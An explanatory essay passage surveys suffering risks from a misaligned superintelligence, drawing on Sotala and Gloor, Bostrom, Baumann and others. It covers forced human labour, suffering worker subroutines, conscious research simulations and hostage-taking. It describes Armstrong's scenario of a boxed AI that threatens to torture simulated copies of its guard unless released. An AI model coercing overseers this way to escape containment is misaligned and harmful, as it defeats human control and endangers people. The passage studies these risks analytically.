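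The sum ignores how unhappy people are and whether they want to go on living. People also tend to predict misery better than they predict getting used to things. Sotala and Gloor mention research on slum dwellers in Calcutta, who were more satisfied with their lives than outsiders might expect and found pleasure in their children, marriages and prayers. They caution that satisfaction isn't the same as freedom from suffering. Day-to-day feelings, they say, depend on things like autonomy and respect, and captives would have little of either.

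Comparing captivity with extinction can also be misleading, because an AI might keep its workers only until robots were cheap enough to replace them, and then let the workers die. The choice would then be between dying now and dying after some years of forced labour. On a crude sum of happiness and misery, the extra years would make things worse if they were mostly miserable. Many captives would want those years anyway, if only because someone might rescue them or the AI might fail.

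Keeping people as workers would probably not count as a suffering risk by Sotala and Gloor's definition, which requires suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. Demographers estimate that about 117 billion people have ever been born. If an AI kept 10 million people at a time and each lived for 50 years, 200,000 new people would enter captivity each year. At that rate, it would take 585,000 years for the number of captives to match the number of people born so far, and that leaves out animals. This captivity would be horrifying, but an AI would have to make new minds to cause suffering on the scale the definition requires.

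### Minds made to be useful

Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate by Bostrom that a single star could power 10²⁵ minds running on computers. If only one in a trillion of these suffered, that would be 10¹³ suffering minds, about 85 times the number of people ever born.

An AI might create such minds as workers. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, which suggests that it may be a simple way to do so. An AI building worker robots or smaller programs to carry out its plans might give them something like pain for the same reason. Sotala and Gloor follow the writer Brian Tomasik in calling these "suffering subroutines".

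Sotala and Gloor also worry that such workers might have bad feelings without good ones. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson theorises that negative emotions prompt specific reactions, such as running away, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. An AI that wanted obedient workers might therefore have a use for fear but not for joy. Bostrom imagines a copied human mind working constantly, like a runner on a steep treadmill who knows that the next break is 49 years away and will also be death. The economist Robin Hanson expects copied workers to be fairly happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that this depends on happiness and productivity going together.

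The AI might instead want information. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for harm that an AI does to conscious minds inside its own computations. An AI studying human psychology could simulate people in enough detail for them to be conscious, put them through many different experiences and delete them afterwards. It could also replace the woman in the locked flat with a simulation, which wouldn't need food. But the AI could run a million copies of that simulation, and if they were conscious, each would be as much a captive as she had been.

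An AI could also hold simulated people hostage. In 2010 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, described an AI locked in a computer that tells its guard it will create conscious copies of him and torture them unless he lets it out. It adds that the copies will all remember this conversation, so he can't be sure that he isn't one of them. If there were a thousand copies, he might put the chance that he is the original at one in 1,001. The guard could switch off the computer, but an AI bargaining with a rival power might be harder to silence.

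Tobias Baumann, co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering, sorts suffering risks into three types by cause. In incidental risks, agents cause suffering as a side effect of pursuing another goal. In agential risks, someone causes harm on purpose, out of hatred or sadism or to carry out a threat. Natural risks involve no agent, as when wild animals starve.

Nearly all the suffering an AI might cause by using people would be incidental, including suffering from forced labour, use as hardware, and simulations run for research. The AI would gain nothing from the suffering and would accept it because avoiding it would mean giving up too much. Hostages are the exception, since their suffering makes the threat work. An AI that simulated the history of life, perhaps to estimate how common aliens are, would reproduce the sort of suffering Baumann calls natural, but as a side effect of its research.

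### Whether useful minds would have to suffer

There is a good argument that most of this won't happen. Ben West, in an essay that Sotala and Gloor discuss, says people who cause suffering are generally "not evil, just lazy". They keep animals in cages because it is a cheap way to get meat, and would happily switch if growing meat from cells became cheaper. Industrial machines likewise reduced the demand for forced labour. An efficient tool usually has nothing in it that could suffer. A forklift that felt tired, for example, would work more slowly.

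Factory farming shows how badly animals kept for use can be treated. Sotala and Gloor cite a figure of 68 billion animals slaughtered for food in 2012. The animals' pain was a by-product that farmers had no use for, but producers who paid to reduce it had higher costs than those who didn't. Suffering can therefore occur on an enormous scale without anyone wanting it, if nobody with power cares enough to pay to remove it.

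But people farm animals because they can't make a machine that turns feed into meat. A superintelligence could design its workers from scratch, so the analogy fits best where it would start from something that already suffers, such as captive people or copies of human minds. An AI in a hurry might use copies because they already work, much as breeders started with wild cattle. With more time, it could remove the ability to suffer, or use what the philosopher David Pearce calls "gradients of bliss", where a mind moves between degrees of pleasure instead of between pleasure and pain.

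Research simulations are harder to make painless. An AI studying how terrified people behave may have to reproduce the terror. But good predictions don't always require a detailed copy. Weather forecasters don't simulate every molecule of air, and a language model can predict what an angry person will write, presumably without being angry. Whether an AI would run conscious simulations depends on how often a rough model is good enough, and a superintelligence would have an incentive to find rough models because they use less computing power.

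An AI that cared about human values could be worse than an indifferent one. In what Sotala and Gloor call "flawed realization", an AI would fill the universe with minds because people value minds, but be mistaken about what makes their lives good. They point out that some Victorians opposed giving women anaesthetics in childbirth because the drugs might cause improper dreams. An AI with similar priorities could create far more suffering than one that wanted only paperclips. This complicates the hope that an AI that cared a little about people would let them survive, since the outcome would depend heavily on what exactly it cared about.

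### Consciousness, suffering and death

Human captives can suffer, but whether simulated minds could depends on an unsolved problem in philosophy. Some philosophers think a computer that processed information in the same way as a brain would have the same experiences. Others think consciousness needs living tissue, or something else that a simulation would lack. John Searle argued that a simulated mind isn't a real mind, just as a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet.

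Sotala and Gloor note that the amount of suffering also depends heavily on how complicated a mind has to be before it can suffer. If very simple programs can suffer, an AI that didn't care about suffering would probably create huge numbers of them by accident. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has suggested, such accidents would be rarer.

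Even a small chance that simulated minds can suffer could dominate the comparison. If the chance is 1 per cent, the example of one mind in a trillion still gives an expected 10¹¹ victims, nearly as many as all the people ever born. People should therefore be cautious about simulating minds, but they should also be suspicious of the calculation, because with numbers this large, a guess about a distant future can outweigh any amount of evidence about nearer dangers.

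People who agreed about consciousness could still disagree about which outcome to fear most. Classical utilitarians treat happiness and suffering as equal and opposite, so they might accept a great deal of suffering for the sake of an even larger number of happy lives, and they see extinction as a terrible loss because it prevents those lives. Someone who thinks helping existing people matters more than creating new ones would still oppose killing everyone, but would be less troubled by the happy people who never came to exist. Someone who believes no amount of happiness can make up for torture would consider almost any large-scale suffering worse than extinction.

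Sotala and Gloor argue that people with these different views should look for measures that reduce one danger without increasing the other. They suggest, for example, giving an AI a fallback goal, a simple and modest aim that it would adopt if its main goal failed certain safety checks. This could backfire if the fallback goal was to reduce suffering, because a rival AI could get its way by threatening to create more of it.
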